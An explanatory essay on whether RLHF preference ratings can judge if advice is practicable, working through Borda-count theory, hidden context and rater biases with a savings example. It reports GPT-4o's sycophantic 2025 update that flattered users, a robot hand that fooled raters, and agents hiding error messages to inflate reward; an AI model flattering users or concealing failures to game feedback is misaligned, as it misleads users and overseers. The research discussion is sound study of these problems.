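# Can human preference ratings tell whether advice is practicable in situations the raters do not share?

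## What do raters judge, and what makes advice practicable?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. After a long first round of training on text, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower task, here answering people well. For part of the fine-tuning, people called raters read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, or give each a score. These judgements are called preference ratings, and the usual method of training on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

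Who is asking matters much more for advice than for a question like "what is the capital of France?", because advice is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. Yet the rater usually knows almost nothing about the asker's money, time, health or surroundings. People do ask chatbots for this kind of advice. OpenAI noted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that many people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", more than it had seen even a year before.

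Take someone who types "How should I save for an emergency?" This could be a salaried worker with a bank account. It could be a day labourer who earns cash and has no account, or a tenant who has an account and also a high-interest loan, with repayments that take most of what the rent leaves over. All three type the same seven words. Suppose a model then produces two answers:

- Answer A: set up an automatic transfer on payday into a separate savings account, until it holds three to six months' expenses.
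- Answer B: put aside a little cash at the end of each day's work, and have a savings group or a relative hold it.

Answer A is generic advice, worded the same way for almost anyone who asks. Answer B is situation-specific, so it fits one set of circumstances and may be useless in another. The salaried worker should follow A, but the labourer can't. The tenant can set up the transfer, but if the loan costs 30% a year and savings earn 4%, every $1,000 put into savings instead of repayments leaves the tenant about $260 worse off after a year. The tenant probably needs a third answer, such as building a small cushion first and then repaying the loan.

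### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts (a prompt is whatever the user types), and the researchers fine-tuned a model on those answers. For each of some 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs of answers per prompt. The researchers used these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Finally, the fine-tuned model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limited how far training could exploit quirks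 in the scores.

The link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference d is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Raters should therefore pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. To fit the scores, developers start with the raters' choices and look for the scores that make those choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a less probable choice has a larger effect on the scores. Adding ten to both scores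 changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

The reward model r takes the prompt and the answer as inputs, with no separate input for the person asking. Our three savers typed the same words, so answer A gets the same score for all of them. If most raters picture a salaried worker, A scores highest, and the labourer gets A too. Researchers call the labourer's lack of a bank account hidden context, meaning information that affects a rating (or would, if the rater had it) but that the reward model doesn't receive. Fitting the model combines the choices of raters who picture different askers into one ranking, somewhat as a Borda count combines votes.

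The scores are also only relative. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, and that every answer on offer may be wrong. If both answers assume that the person asking has a bank account, the rater still picks one, and the model is fitted to that choice like any other.

### The raters and their instructions

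The raters for InstructGPT were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI reported roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34. Some of them may well have known more about saving without a bank than the researchers did. But nobody matched raters to askers, so it was luck whether a rater with that knowledge got a prompt that called for it.

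Newer efforts are larger and more specialised. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an open dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed work experience as software engineers. The prompts came from logs of strangers' conversations with chatbots. Three to five people independently judged each pair of responses, on a scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet but not use a language model.

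How the researchers filtered the ratings matters more for advice. They kept the three ratings that agreed most with each other, and threw out the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart. They reasoned that such a gap suggests an overly subjective task, or raters who overlooked something important. This is a sensible way to remove noise, but on the savings question it could also remove an informative rating. If three raters picture someone with a salary and a fourth pictures the labourer, the fourth rating is the outlier and is discarded. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and Wang and colleagues cite the filtering as one cause.

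Users are raters too when they click thumbs up or down or choose between two answers shown side by side. A user at least knows their own situation, but their rating can reflect more than whether the advice is practicable. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, adding thumbs data to its reward signals among other changes. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI judged that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

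Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with an open question about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the answers. Using a different rater guards against flattery, but it also excludes the one rater who knows the prompt writer's circumstances, such as whether they have a bank account.

The best public evidence of what raters are told "helpful" means still comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues describe a helpful model as one that follows instructions and also infers what the user intended. Contractors had to try to infer that intention from the prompt, and to skip prompts that were very unclear. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, they were to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but the other two in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that labellers could misread what the user intended, because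 "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts".

Besides ranking the answers, contractors filled in a checklist for each one, covering overall quality from 1 to 7, made-up facts, harmful advice, sexual and violent content, and several other things. It had no item for whether the user could carry out the advice. The closest item was whether the answer satisfied a constraint given in the instruction, which contractors could use to flag answer A only if the labourer had written "I don't have a bank account". The researchers dropped an earlier item, which had contractors mark answers as potentially harmful, because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text, and judging practicability requires similar speculation.

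Companies may have since added a question about feasibility. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*, part of a 2026 course, that outsiders normally don't see the instructions that laboratories give to raters.

### How much training still rests on human ratings

Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not publicly known, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. In *Lecture 7*, he says feedback from model judges (language models that stand in for human raters) has become the default. Price is an obvious reason. He estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while a model's costs less than a cent. Early studies claimed that model judges could replace people entirely, but later ones found that the best mixture sends the hard cases to people and most of the rest to models.

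AI companies still use human ratings. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still see their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data even though they had the strongest models. OpenAI uses ratings as one of several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave.

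A model can also use written principles of that sort to make the comparisons itself. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judge reads a prompt, two answers and some principles, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. Training then continues as in ordinary RLHF. A rubric is more specific. It lists criteria for one prompt, some strict requirements and some softer, and a judge checks them one by one. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, call rubrics and preferences the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where nobody can simply verify the answer.

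The researchers also compared pairwise choices with rubric scores. Practising lawyers assessed model-written work on 30 legal tasks, with the work deliberately produced at three levels of quality. Pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better than rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15, and took less than half the time. This is good evidence that experts' preferences can reflect quality that a checklist misses. However, the lawyers were judging legal documents, and no client had to act on them.

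One method can also supply training data for another. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used people's choices between research reports to train a model that writes rubrics. Its rubrics matched people's choices on new reports about 65% of the time, compared with about 61% when a model judge supplied the training signal. Human ratings affect such a pipeline indirectly. They probably now make up a small share of all the judgements used in training but have more influence than that share suggests.

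The exact share matters less for practicability than one might expect, because a model judge that reads the savings question has the same seven words as a human rater. A rubric could include the line "works without a bank account", but only if its writer thinks of the labourer. Yang and colleagues note that rubrics are known to miss whatever their writers did not anticipate.

### What makes advice practicable

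Implementation research, which developed mostly around health care, studies why programmes that work in trials so often fail to take hold elsewhere. *Outcomes for implementation research* (Proctor and colleagues, 2011) proposed eight outcomes that researchers should measure separately from whether a treatment works. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research* (Proctor, Bunger and colleagues, 2023) restates the definitions of three that are easy to confuse. Acceptability is whether the people involved find a programme or treatment agreeable or satisfactory. Appropriateness is how well it seems to fit the context or the problem. Feasibility is the extent to which people can successfully use it in a given setting.

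The savers' cases show how these three qualities can differ. The labourer may like the idea of an automatic transfer, so answer A is acceptable but not feasible. Answer B is feasible for the labourer, who may still hate having a relative know how much money there is. For the tenant, A is feasible and perhaps attractive, but it fits the problem poorly while the loan is outstanding. *mHealth Intervention to Promote Nonexercise Physical Activity*, a study of patients with type 2 diabetes, notes that researchers have used the three terms interchangeably. A rater who gives one overall verdict has no reason to distinguish the three qualities.

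The word "practicability" comes from APEASE, a British checklist for judging policy on acceptability, practicability, effectiveness, affordability, side-effects and equity. *Achieving behaviour change* (West, Michie and colleagues, 2020), a guide for government, recommends using it to judge any proposal. Under APEASE, a proposal is practicable if people can implement it at scale in the intended context, with the materials and staff available. In the guide's worked example on harmful drinking, a mass media campaign scores 8 out of 10 for practicability and 1 for effectiveness.

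They also hold that a proposal that fails any one of the criteria should be dropped or changed, however effective it might be. When experts sorted 23 options for a London stop-smoking programme this way, the three they took forward were practicable and affordable but did not have the greatest potential impact. An overall preference rating has no such rule unless the rater happens to apply one, so clear prose and a reassuring tone can make up for a step that the reader can't take.

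Both frameworks are about programmes that organisations run, so advice to one person needs a more personal definition. A piece of advice is practicable if that person could carry it out with the money, time, skills, permissions and surroundings they have. This includes affordability, which is a separate criterion in APEASE, because someone who can't pay for what the advice requires usually can't follow it. A person's situation consists of the facts that determine whether advice is practicable for them.

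Practicability does not depend on willingness. West and colleagues explain behaviour by capability, opportunity and motivation, and practicability covers the first two. The salaried worker who never gets round to setting up the transfer has still received practicable advice. The distinction is less clear in *Challenges and Mitigation Strategies in the Development and Feasibility Assessment* (Chau, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a phone app for depression in Vietnam. Low motivation and poor concentration, both symptoms of depression, make such an app harder to use, and it is debatable whether that difficulty is a matter of ability or willingness. The project also shows that effectiveness does not guarantee feasibility, since the in-person programme behind the app had worked in an earlier randomised trial, but the app still ran into poor uptake, technical faults and a digital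 divide.

Practicability is also separate from truth and safety. Automatic transfers help many people save, and recommending them is not dangerous, but the labourer has no account to transfer from. Keeping all one's savings in a tin at home is practicable but unsafe, because the money is easy to steal. So finding that raters catch false or harmful answers does not show whether they also catch impracticable ones.

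### Three ways a rater can fail

Suppose the labourer asks, and a rater prefers answer A. There are at least three explanations.

The rater may not know about the missing account, because the prompt didn't mention it. Casper and colleagues call this partial observability and give the example of a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who watched two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it looked as if it was grasping, and viewers couldn't tell the difference. Taking more care doesn't help the rater in such a case, because what makes the answer good or bad is not on the screen.

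A rater may also have the relevant fact but not see what it implies. The labourer writes "I get paid in cash each day", and a rater who has had a salary and a bank account for twenty years doesn't wonder whether the labourer has a payday for the transfer or an account to send it from. The tenant mentions a loan, and the rater doesn't know that its interest far exceeds anything savings could earn. Casper and colleagues argue that people can give poor feedback on hard tasks even with perfect information and plenty of time. They cite an experiment in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors despite having no time limit. The same problem clearly applies to raters who work outside their expertise.

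The last possibility is that the rater understands the obstacle but gives it too little weight. The rater notices that the labourer would have to open an account first, but still prefers A because it is thorough and well organised. Opening that account may require papers the labourer doesn't have and a day without pay. Haste explains some of this. Casper and colleagues note that companies often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners. But a rater with plenty of time could still misjudge how hard an obstacle is for someone else.

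These problems need different remedies. A description of the asker gives raters a fact they lacked, while choosing raters with the right knowledge helps when the fact was stated but its implications could be missed. Neither remedy is sure to help a rater who already knew about the missing account and thought it a minor inconvenience.

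## Why can training on ratings favour generic advice?

Suppose raters made none of these mistakes. Each rater has a particular situation in mind, knows which answers are practicable in it, and always picks the more useful answer. A reward model trained on their choices can still give its highest score to generic advice, because training combines the choices of raters who have different situations in mind.

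*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem with an imaginary company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, and their preferences depend on income, which is the hidden context in this example. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US programme that helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 50. Mentioning the grant then produces an average benefit of 9.2 points, but four out of five comparisons favour an answer that leaves it out.

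### What the reward model learns

Write z for the situation a rater has in mind, and u(a, z) for how much answer a is worth in that situation. The rater picks whichever answer is worth more, and picks at random if they are worth the same. Across all raters, answer a then beats answer b in some share of comparisons, p(a, b). There are two natural ways to rank the answers:

- Expected benefit is the average of u(a, z) over all situations, with common situations counting for more.
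- The Borda count is the average share of comparisons that an answer wins: BC(a) = (1/n) × the sum of p(a, b) over all n answers b. An answer's comparison with itself counts as one half.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule whose ranking need not match the answers' expected benefit. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

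Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. When the scores fit the choices as well as possible, raising or lowering one answer's score a little can't reduce the loss. With the Bradley–Terry formula, this means that the average win rate the scores predict for each answer equals its actual one:

BC(a) = the average over all b of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

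The right-hand side increases with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The equation has no term for how much better the winning answer was.

### The savings question, worked through

Answer A was the automatic transfer, and answer B was cash kept with a savings group or a relative. Answer C is the tenant's (build a small cushion, then repay the loan), and answer G is vaguer: "Work out what you spend, set a target and put aside whatever you can." Anyone can follow G, but it does little good. A chatbot might also give A to almost anyone, but only the salaried worker benefits much from it, so A counts here as that worker's specific answer.

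Suppose each specific answer is worth 10 in the situation it addresses and 0 elsewhere, and G is worth 1 everywhere. Of the raters, 40% picture the salaried worker, 35% the labourer and 25% the tenant.

| Answer | Worth to salaried worker | Worth to labourer | Worth to tenant | Borda count | Expected benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G (generic) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| A (automatic transfer) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 4 |
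| B (cash savings group) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.469 | 3.5 |
| C (cushion, then loan) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.406 | 2.5 |

G beats A among the 60% of raters who don't picture the salaried worker, B among 65%, and C among 75%. Its comparison with itself counts as one half, so its Borda count is (0.60 + 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.625. A beats G among only 40%. Against B, A wins among the same 40% and gets half of the 25% who picture the tenant and find both answers worthless, for a total of 0.525. The same calculation against C gives 0.575, so A's Borda count is (0.40 + 0.525 + 0.575 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.500.

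The reward model therefore ranks G first, even though G has the lowest expected benefit of the four answers. G wins because every rater ranks it second. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Borda count in effect replaces an answer's worth in each situation with its percentile among the available answers, then averages those percentiles across situations. For a rater who pictures the salaried worker, A's percentile is 0.875 and G's is 0.625. These percentiles would stay the same if A were worth 1,000 to that worker instead of 10.

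G's Borda count is 0.625 regardless of how the raters divide among the three situations. A specific answer has a Borda count of 0.25 + 0.625p, where p is the share of raters who picture its situation, so it overtakes G only when p exceeds 60%. Its expected benefit is 10p, compared with 1 for G, so when p is between 10% and 60%, the specific answer does more good than G on average but scores lower.

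Solving the equation above puts G about 0.52 points ahead of A. Halpern and colleagues point out that training can magnify small gaps like this one, because the ideal result of RLHF multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If β is 10, an answer with G's score that was as likely as A before training becomes nearly 200 times as likely as A afterwards.

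If all the raters were in the salaried worker's situation, A would win every comparison and have a Borda count of 0.875, G would stay at 0.625, and B and C would fall to 0.25. The chatbot would then give A to everyone. A uniform group of raters thus produces good advice for people like them and impracticable advice for others. Recruiting more varied raters, on its own, may just replace this error with advice that is practicable for everyone but helps nobody much.

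It is also debatable whether ranking G first is an error. A has the highest average benefit, but it gives 60% of askers nothing. Halpern and colleagues discuss welfare measures that favour broad benefit, such as Nash welfare, which multiplies people's benefits together instead of adding them. By that measure G is the best single answer, because every other answer gives somebody no benefit and so scores zero. Siththaranjan and colleagues likewise warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. But a reward model would rank G first even if its designer wanted the highest average benefit.

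### How much depends on the assumptions

The result depends on the value of specific answers varying a lot between situations while the value of the generic answer hardly varies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, the reward model's ranking matches expected benefit. That condition may roughly hold when the hidden context is a rater's mood or carelessness. It fails when one answer helps everyone slightly and another helps a few people a lot.

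They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by expected benefit from comparisons like these, however many it has. In the savings question, if each specific answer were worth 2 instead of 10, the expected benefits of A, B and C would be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. G would then be the best answer by either measure, but every rater would make exactly the same choices as before, so an algorithm couldn't use those choices to distinguish the two cases.

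Real raters are less consistent than this, which could help. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so raters are less consistent when two answers are closer in worth. A rater who finds G worth 1 and A worth 0 would then pick G only 73% of the time, while one who pictures the salaried worker would almost always pick A over G. Redoing the savings calculation this way gives G a Borda count of 0.491 and A 0.540, so A wins. But this reversal is fragile, because G would win again if raters with that slight preference for G acted on it more than about 81% of the time.

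Raters can prefer one answer to another equally often whether the stakes are small or large. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) observe that raters would choose an answer without a spelling mistake nearly 100% of the time, and would choose one without dangerous medical errors just as often. Raters might reject an impracticable step as consistently as a medical error if they agree that it is bad, but if most of them miss it, their ratings could make it look like a matter of taste.

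Gölz and colleagues also prove limits that hold even when the wavering is informative. They measure a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers. In the savings example with decisive raters, distortion is 4. When each rater supplies one comparison, every method's worst-case distortion grows in proportion to how decisive the raters are. Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF that looks for answers that do well in head-to-head comparisons with all others, has the best possible guarantee on worst-case distortion. It would still choose G in the table above, because G beats each of the other answers.

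Results also depend on which answers raters compare. Suppose 65% of raters picture the salaried worker, 20% the labourer and 15% the tenant. A scores highest, with 0.656 to G's 0.625. If one paraphrase of B and one of C are added to the pool, G wins by 0.692 to A's 0.683, even though the raters' preferences are the same. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a known weakness of Borda counts that matters more for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer.

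The pool of candidate answers could also lack a better one. An answer that covers all three cases ("if you have an account, do this; if you're paid in cash, do that") might be worth 9 to each saver, slightly less than a tailored answer because the reader has to find the right part. It would then beat G with every rater and win overall, unless more than about 71% of raters pictured the same saver. But *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that models' candidate answers were too alike for standard methods to learn differing preferences from them, even when the candidates came from several models. That study concerned differences in values, and nobody seems to have checked whether candidate answers are equally alike in the circumstances they assume.

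In theory, the compromise doesn't always win either. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, construct a case with three queries and three strategies. One strategy is best for two of the queries, another is best for the third, and a compromise comes second every time. The compromise has the highest total benefit, but a Borda count, which here gives two points for first place and one for second, scores it 3 and the strategy that wins twice 4. A Borda count can therefore undervalue a versatile answer when most raters share a favourite, though it can also overvalue a bland one when raters are divided.

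There is some evidence that this affects real models, though not on advice. For 50 maths and reasoning questions, Zhao and colleagues paired a correct answer that went straight to the result with a correct one that reconsidered its steps. A model judge, Gemini 2.0 Pro, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Raters who have bank accounts might similarly give a lower rating to an answer that spends a paragraph on people who don't.

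### What would fix it

Recording how strongly raters prefer an answer would restore the ranking by expected benefit. Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 of these judgements. The raters reported that this took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing between the answers. A model trained on the amounts predicted amounts for new pairs with 56% less error than one trained on choices alone. The test somewhat favoured the first model, since only that model had seen amounts in training, and the raters did not actually pay anything. The result still suggests that their answers contained real information about how strong their preferences were.

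An easier change is to ask raters for less precision. Zhao and colleagues suggest that raters could call a pair a tie unless one answer is significantly better. If raters on the savings question ignored differences of 1 point, the Borda counts would become 0.575 for A, 0.55 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.375 for G, which would rank the answers in the same order as expected benefit. They also cite a result from voting theory that adding a small number of actual scores to the comparisons is enough to keep the worst-case loss within a constant factor. Raters could supply some of these scores by flagging especially poor answers, such as those that include a step the asker can't take.

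However, neither change helps the labourer. With perfect information about strength, the reward model ranks A first. A is worth 10 to the salaried worker and nothing to the other two. The average is 4. If the chatbot knew each saver's situation, it could give everyone an answer worth 10.

This makes it much more valuable for the prompt to state the situation. "I'm paid in cash and have no bank account; how should I save?" is a different prompt and gets its own scores. If raters take in these details, they all have the labourer in mind and B wins. The argument from hidden context then no longer applies, because the reward model receives the context. A chatbot could achieve the same result by asking about the bank account before answering.

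The Borda theorem assumes that each answer can be scored independently, but a real reward model computes all its scores with one set of parameters, so fitting one comparison can disturb another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees which is better. Even if the labourer's raters were unanimous, the model could rank their preferred answer lower because of a pattern it learned from thousands of salaried workers' prompts.

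Zhao and colleagues go further by removing disagreement between raters and treating the queries as the voters. They model a language model as a set of strategies learned before fine-tuning, plus a rule that assigns queries to strategies, and assume that there are far more possible queries than the model can tell apart. They also assume that raters provide unlimited, error-free comparisons. Even so, for any such model and any training method, there is some measure of benefit on which the trained model falls short of the best available model by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies. Training on scores instead of comparisons would lead to the best available model with enough data, even if the scores were noisy.

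This matters for practicability because a model may be given the detail "I get paid in cash each day" and still handle the question like any other savings question. It then has to use one strategy for people who need different ones, and comparisons don't show which compromise does the most good. The theorem covers only the worst case, though, and doesn't establish how often ordinary advice comes close to it.

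### Detecting hidden context

If designers can't remove hidden context, they would at least like to know where it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a rater prefers a to b is

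Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another version the model spreads probability over a set of fixed score levels. A large spread means that something outside the prompt and the answer affects how much the answer is worth.

They summarise a whole dataset with r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for. To test this measure, they used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and trained models without labels showing which quality had been judged. With the mean-and-deviation version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure indicated that the models lacked information that affected the scores. For comparison, r² for the true values in the savings table is about 0.07, because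 nearly all the variation comes from the situation.

It is less clear how to respond to a large spread. The researchers tried a cautious rule that scores each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. They tested it on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into harmful answers. With the fixed-level version, the reward model preferred the harmful response on 13% of these prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. For advice, the same rule would probably make things worse. The bottom of A's range is 0 and the bottom of G's is 1, so the rule selects the generic answer. A large spread would be more useful as a signal to find out more about the asker.

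Comparisons alone don't fully determine the spreads. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They fix the scale by adding two rough labels per answer, one for whether it clears a low bar and one for whether it clears a high bar. If 84% of judgements put an answer above the low bar and 50% above the high bar, its mean is at the high bar and its standard deviation is the distance between the two bars. In their experiments the labels came from existing scores, other reward models and model judges, so they would not reflect the labourer's missing account.

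Disagreement is common enough in real data for detection to matter. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual ratings behind two datasets and found that raters' preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Ordinary reward models' scores barely reflected this disagreement. One leading model of the time gave its favoured answer an average 84% chance of winning where raters agreed, and 76% where most raters had called the pair a tie. The paper's own distributional models were clearly better at telling divided pairs from agreed ones. Similarly, in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), a model whose score distributions can have several peaks produced them more often where raters disagreed strongly. Such a distribution could represent answer A, which is worth either 10 or 0.

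But most of this disagreement had little to do with practicability. When Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample by cause, about 20% of cases involved prompts open to more than one reading, and around 40% involved how long the answer should be. A model that flags disagreement will therefore flag many disagreements about length. It will also miss cases where the raters agree because they all picture a salaried worker.

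It can even be unclear whether a split reflects lasting differences between raters. If 60% choose G over A, they may have different situations in mind, they may all be unsure, or they may see no real difference and be guessing. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices can't separate these explanations. Asking some raters the same question twice helps. With a 60–40 split, two different raters disagree 48% of the time. If individual raters never contradict themselves, the whole split reflects lasting differences, and if they also contradict themselves 48% of the time, it is noise. Letting raters abstain reveals when they see no real difference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota tested this only on simulated data, and a lasting difference could still reflect taste rather than circumstances.

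### Raters who see only part of what matters

So far each rater has had one situation in mind. A more thoughtful rater might realise that any of the three savers could have asked the question. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies such raters, who fill the gaps in what they know with beliefs. Here the rater lacks information, whereas in hidden context theory the learning algorithm lacks information that the rater has.

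In the savings question, a rater who thinks there is a 40% chance that the asker is salaried would value A at 4 and G at 1, and would choose A. So G wins when different raters each picture one saver, but not when every rater weighs up all three. If raters also overestimate the share of askers with a salary and a bank account, putting it at 80%, for example, they value A at 8, and the reward model learns the overestimate.

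Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF in this setting maximises how good results look to the rater, given the rater's beliefs. They compare the truly best model with a worse one that looks best to the rater. RLHF favours the worse model, which must show at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, raters overestimate its results by more than they would overestimate the best model's. In overjustification, it gives up real benefit to stop raters underestimating its results, much as a PhD student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leave no time to plan the next week's.

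Their examples involve an AI agent that installs software while a rater reads only the log. If the agent hides error messages and the rater isn't suspicious enough, it earns a higher reward than if it had left them visible. A chatbot answering the savings question differs from this agent because neither it nor the rater can see whether the asker has an account. But its answer can similarly look complete because it leaves out what could go wrong. "Set up an automatic transfer on payday" reads better than the same advice followed by a list of the documents a bank will ask for, unless the rater already suspects that opening an account could be hard.

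Knowing what raters believe would help, but would not always be enough. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact description of a simulated rater's beliefs. It found the best behaviour in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They also prove that some uncertainty can remain no matter how much data there is. When two outcomes look identical to the rater, comparisons show only their average value, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. For answer A, that average covers askers with and without a bank account, and more ratings of the same seven words will not show the answer's value to each group.

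## Which features of advice do raters reward?

A rater who doesn't know whether the asker has a bank account still has to pick an answer, and can judge only by what is on the screen. It therefore matters which visible features raise ratings, and whether advice with those features is easier to carry out.

### The number of suggestions

*Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) reports a series of studies in which 8,693 adults played a game after reading advice from earlier players. Players had 60 seconds to find as many words as they could in a four-by-four grid of letters (Young, 2022, *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*). One group played six rounds and then wrote advice for a new group. Advice from the best performers helped the new players no more than advice from anyone else, but the new players rated it as the best without knowing how well its writers had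 played.

The researchers then looked for an explanation. The number of separate suggestions mattered, rather than how articulate or authoritative the writing was, and the best performers made more suggestions.

These players were better placed to judge advice than someone rating a chatbot's answers, because they faced the same task as the advisers and could try the advice themselves, yet they still mistook quantity for quality. One possible reason, according to Young, is that players could follow only one good suggestion at a time. If so, the longer advice was less practicable than it looked, and players with more time might have benefited from it.

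Extra suggestions can also make advice more practicable. Suppose each tip about saving has a 30% chance of being usable by a particular reader, independently of the other tips. A single tip then leaves 70% of readers with nothing they can use, while ten tips leave fewer than 3%. But the reader has to find the usable tip, and someone who tries only the first one gains nothing from the other nine. A rater can see at a glance that there are ten tips, but will find it much harder to work out which of them the labourer could follow.

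### Length, lists and confident wording

Longer answers usually contain more suggestions, so we can't tell from choices between ordinary answers whether raters like length itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, either length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The researchers compared these judgements with those of four reward models and three language models used as judges.

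People chose the longer version in about 34% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60%. For the version with more jargon, the rates were 21% for people and 48% for the reward models. The reward models preferred lists almost 90% of the time, and people preferred them about as often. People were split roughly evenly on flattery, but the model judges chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs.

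Reward models give higher scores to answers with jargon even though people don't prefer them, which is odd because the models are trained on people's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked 2,500 comparisons from the training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54% of the time, and when only one was a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In ordinary answers, these features occur alongside others. A knowledgeable answer may contain more technical terms, for example, and a reward model can learn to reward the terms instead of the knowledge.

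This also fits the word game, where players liked extra suggestions. The rewritten answers had extra words but little or no extra content. People seem to like extra suggestions but not extra words alone, though a reward model trained on their choices can end up rewarding both.

These features are weak evidence of whether advice is practicable. A list may make steps easier to follow, and jargon makes them harder for anyone who doesn't know the terms. But advice that starts with "open a savings account" is no more useful to the labourer as a numbered list than as a paragraph.

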